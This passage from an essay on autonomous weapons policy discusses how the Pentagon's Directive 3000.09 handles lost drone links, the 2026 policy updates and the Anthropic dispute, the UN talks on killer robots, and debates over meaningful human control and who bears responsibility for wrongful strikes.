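The requirement about time and area also covers other operational constraints. If the commander had required that nobody be within 100 metres, the drone would have to stop or request input when its software detected twelve people. Without such a condition, little in the directive would stop the drone from striking the vehicle its operator selected.

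The 2012 version explicitly said that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost contact, it could not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies the same limit, whether or not the link works. This limit does not require a drone to stop when it loses contact, so a jammed drone may finish its attack on the selected launcher.

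The directive's drafters knew that links fail. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version's list of causes of failure, which includes degraded communications, human error and enemy cyberattacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) found a similar list in the later version. It also found that the definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator", though the directive separately defines an operator as a person. The directive leaves designers and commanders to decide how long an order should stay in force after the link is lost. It also sets no maximum age for the information an operator uses to select a target.

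CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive's tests would then apply to that software, where much of the bad information enters. Stricter rules for autonomous missiles would not have affected the faulty database entry behind the Minab strike.

### An update that nobody outside has seen

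On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. An opinion piece published the week of the deadline, Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, treated the update as still to come, and no outlet appears to have reported a new version by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it, and in either case the public cannot tell what it changes.

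NSPM-11 gives some idea of where policy is heading. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link, so it seems to fail this definition until contact returns, unless limits programmed beforehand count as control. The updated directive could usefully settle whether they do.

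A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Hegseth, warning that weakening the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff for reducing civilian harm. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally closes its bases to American forces. This danger is particularly relevant to remote operators. Existing policy does not guarantee caution either. In the GAO review of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, according to KJZZ.

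The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. Bloomberg News reports that the version approved in April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor it, and says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Under the doctrine, AI would compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target, which could help with outdated records if the platforms' data are independent. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

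#### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier may also want to set limits. Anthropic, an AI company whose software runs on the Pentagon's classified networks, had a dispute with the department that became public in February. Bloomberg News reported that the company insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By October, the company was asking a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

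NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend or prevent them from using it. There is a good argument for this, since a supplier knows even less about the battle than a remote operator does, and commanders answer to an elected government. But the supplier may know better than anyone how its software fails. Better test results could resolve Anthropic's objection about reliability, but not its claim that a human should decide, because that claim does not depend on how often the machine is right.

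#### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). It is planned to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The president can create the command and then notify Congress, but its commander needs the Senate's approval and its planned powers over budgets and purchasing may require legislation (National Law Review). A Senate defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. That command would see failures in the field early, but it would also be under pressure to quickly deploy the weapons it was testing.

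### Other states and the United Nations

Other governments use different words for human involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while related British guidance refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. China has proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons, and one feature of that class is that nobody can stop the weapons once they start. A drone that normally accepts a recall would fall outside that class, even when an enemy is jamming its link and nobody can stop it.

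States have discussed common rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. In September 2026 they agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

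The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without binding rules on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Decisions under the treaty need consensus, so any member can block one. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate".

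The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its definition of an autonomous weapon closely matches the American one. A treaty using the ICRC's definition would restrict a drone that searches the fields for launchers, but perhaps not a drone that strikes a particular vehicle its operator chose from an old photograph. The second drone may be more dangerous, though, if the photograph is wrong and the first drone has a clear view.

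### Is an uninformed approval still human control?

Campaigners for meaningful human control argue that a person has to judge each attack, because whether the deaths of a dozen villagers would be excessive is a value judgement, and only a person can answer for it afterwards. Critics object that an operator who approves a strike from a half-hour-old photograph exercises very little judgement.

Supporters of the idea anticipated this objection. In a 2016 briefing for UN delegates, Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer, without real awareness, is not in control in any substantive sense. Their conditions for control included accurate information and a timely chance to intervene. By that standard, the critics are right that the operator's approval at the farm track is control in name only. The two sides then disagree about the remedy. Campaigners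 would inform the operator or call off the strike, while critics would let the better-informed machine decide.

The critics' best argument is that calling off the drone may lead to something worse. If the commander uses artillery instead, the shells can't be stopped in flight to spare anyone. Arkin, who designed the "ethical governor", has long argued that machines might one day comply with the law of war better than soldiers, partly because they don't panic or want revenge.

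Campaigners can reply that although the drone has better information about the vehicle, it may not have received news of the ceasefire. A single message can also inform the operator, but it can't make software recognize surrender if the software has no category for it. This reply is strong while the link works but much weaker once it has failed.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that control has two conditions. The system must respond to the facts and reasons that matter morally to the people in charge, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands it and accepts responsibility for it. A drone that follows an uninformed operator's commands fails the first condition, because it acts the same way whether or not the villagers are there. A drone that searches for launchers by itself may fail the second if nobody understands how it selects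 targets.

A one-way veto helps with the first condition without weakening the second. Rules could require a person to approve every strike and still let the machine withhold fire on its own, since withholding fire is not a use of force. Both campaigners and critics could accept that, but they would still disagree about whether a drone that finds a new launcher while its link is down should be allowed to strike it.

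### Who answers?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly answer for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. Its programmers could not foresee what it would do, its commander did not control it, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Later writers call this a responsibility gap. Suppose the drone at the farm track kills the villagers. Who could most easily have prevented it depends on what went wrong:

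| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The analyst misread the photograph and nobody checked it | The analyst, and the commander who relied on one report |
| The photograph was old and nobody required a fresh look | The commander |
| The image of the people arrived and the operator approved the strike anyway | The operator |
| The software missed people in smoke, as the tests had shown it might | Whoever cleared the drone to fly in smoke |
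| The software detected people but had no instruction to hold fire | The designer, and the officials who accepted the design |
| Jamming blocked a recall | The commander who decided how long the order would last |

In most versions of this scenario, someone made a decision that an investigator could examine. Responsibility is harder to assign when each person may have acted reasonably on the information others supplied, as in the Chinese embassy case, which involved no autonomy. The gap in responsibility then comes less from the machine than from dividing one decision among many people.

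The law on commanders' responsibility is hard to apply to these strikes. Commanders answer for crimes by subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so commanders would have to answer for their own decision to send it. Just Security says it is unclear whether responsibility could reach a commander who approved a drone swarm's attack on a tank formation if the swarm later hunted down scattered tanks unlawfully. A commander who knew the swarm might do this and set no limits seems a good candidate for responsibility.

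If careful tests put the drone's failure rate at 1 in 1,000, and the commander had good reason to accept that risk, a strike may still kill villagers without anyone having done wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in 2016 that a society can decide how reliable such weapons must be and hold people responsible for meeting that standard. Their proposal resolves the worry about unpredictable machines only if somebody has measured the failure rate in conditions like those of the strike.

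In practice, the operator may get the blame, fairly or not. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An operator who approved a strike after a false "no civilians" message could easily end up in this position. The log records the approval under the operator's name, but the decision to test the software only in clear air may be in a contract that investigators don't read.

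A state can be responsible for a strike even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. The United States paid China $28 million for the damaged embassy and paid the victims $4.5 million, while maintaining that the bombing was a mistake. Compensation does not show which person or design choice caused a death, but a drone's records could, because they can include when each image reached the operator, what the software labelled and whether a recall was sent but never arrived. Victims' families can use that evidence only if the state holding it lets someone independent see it.
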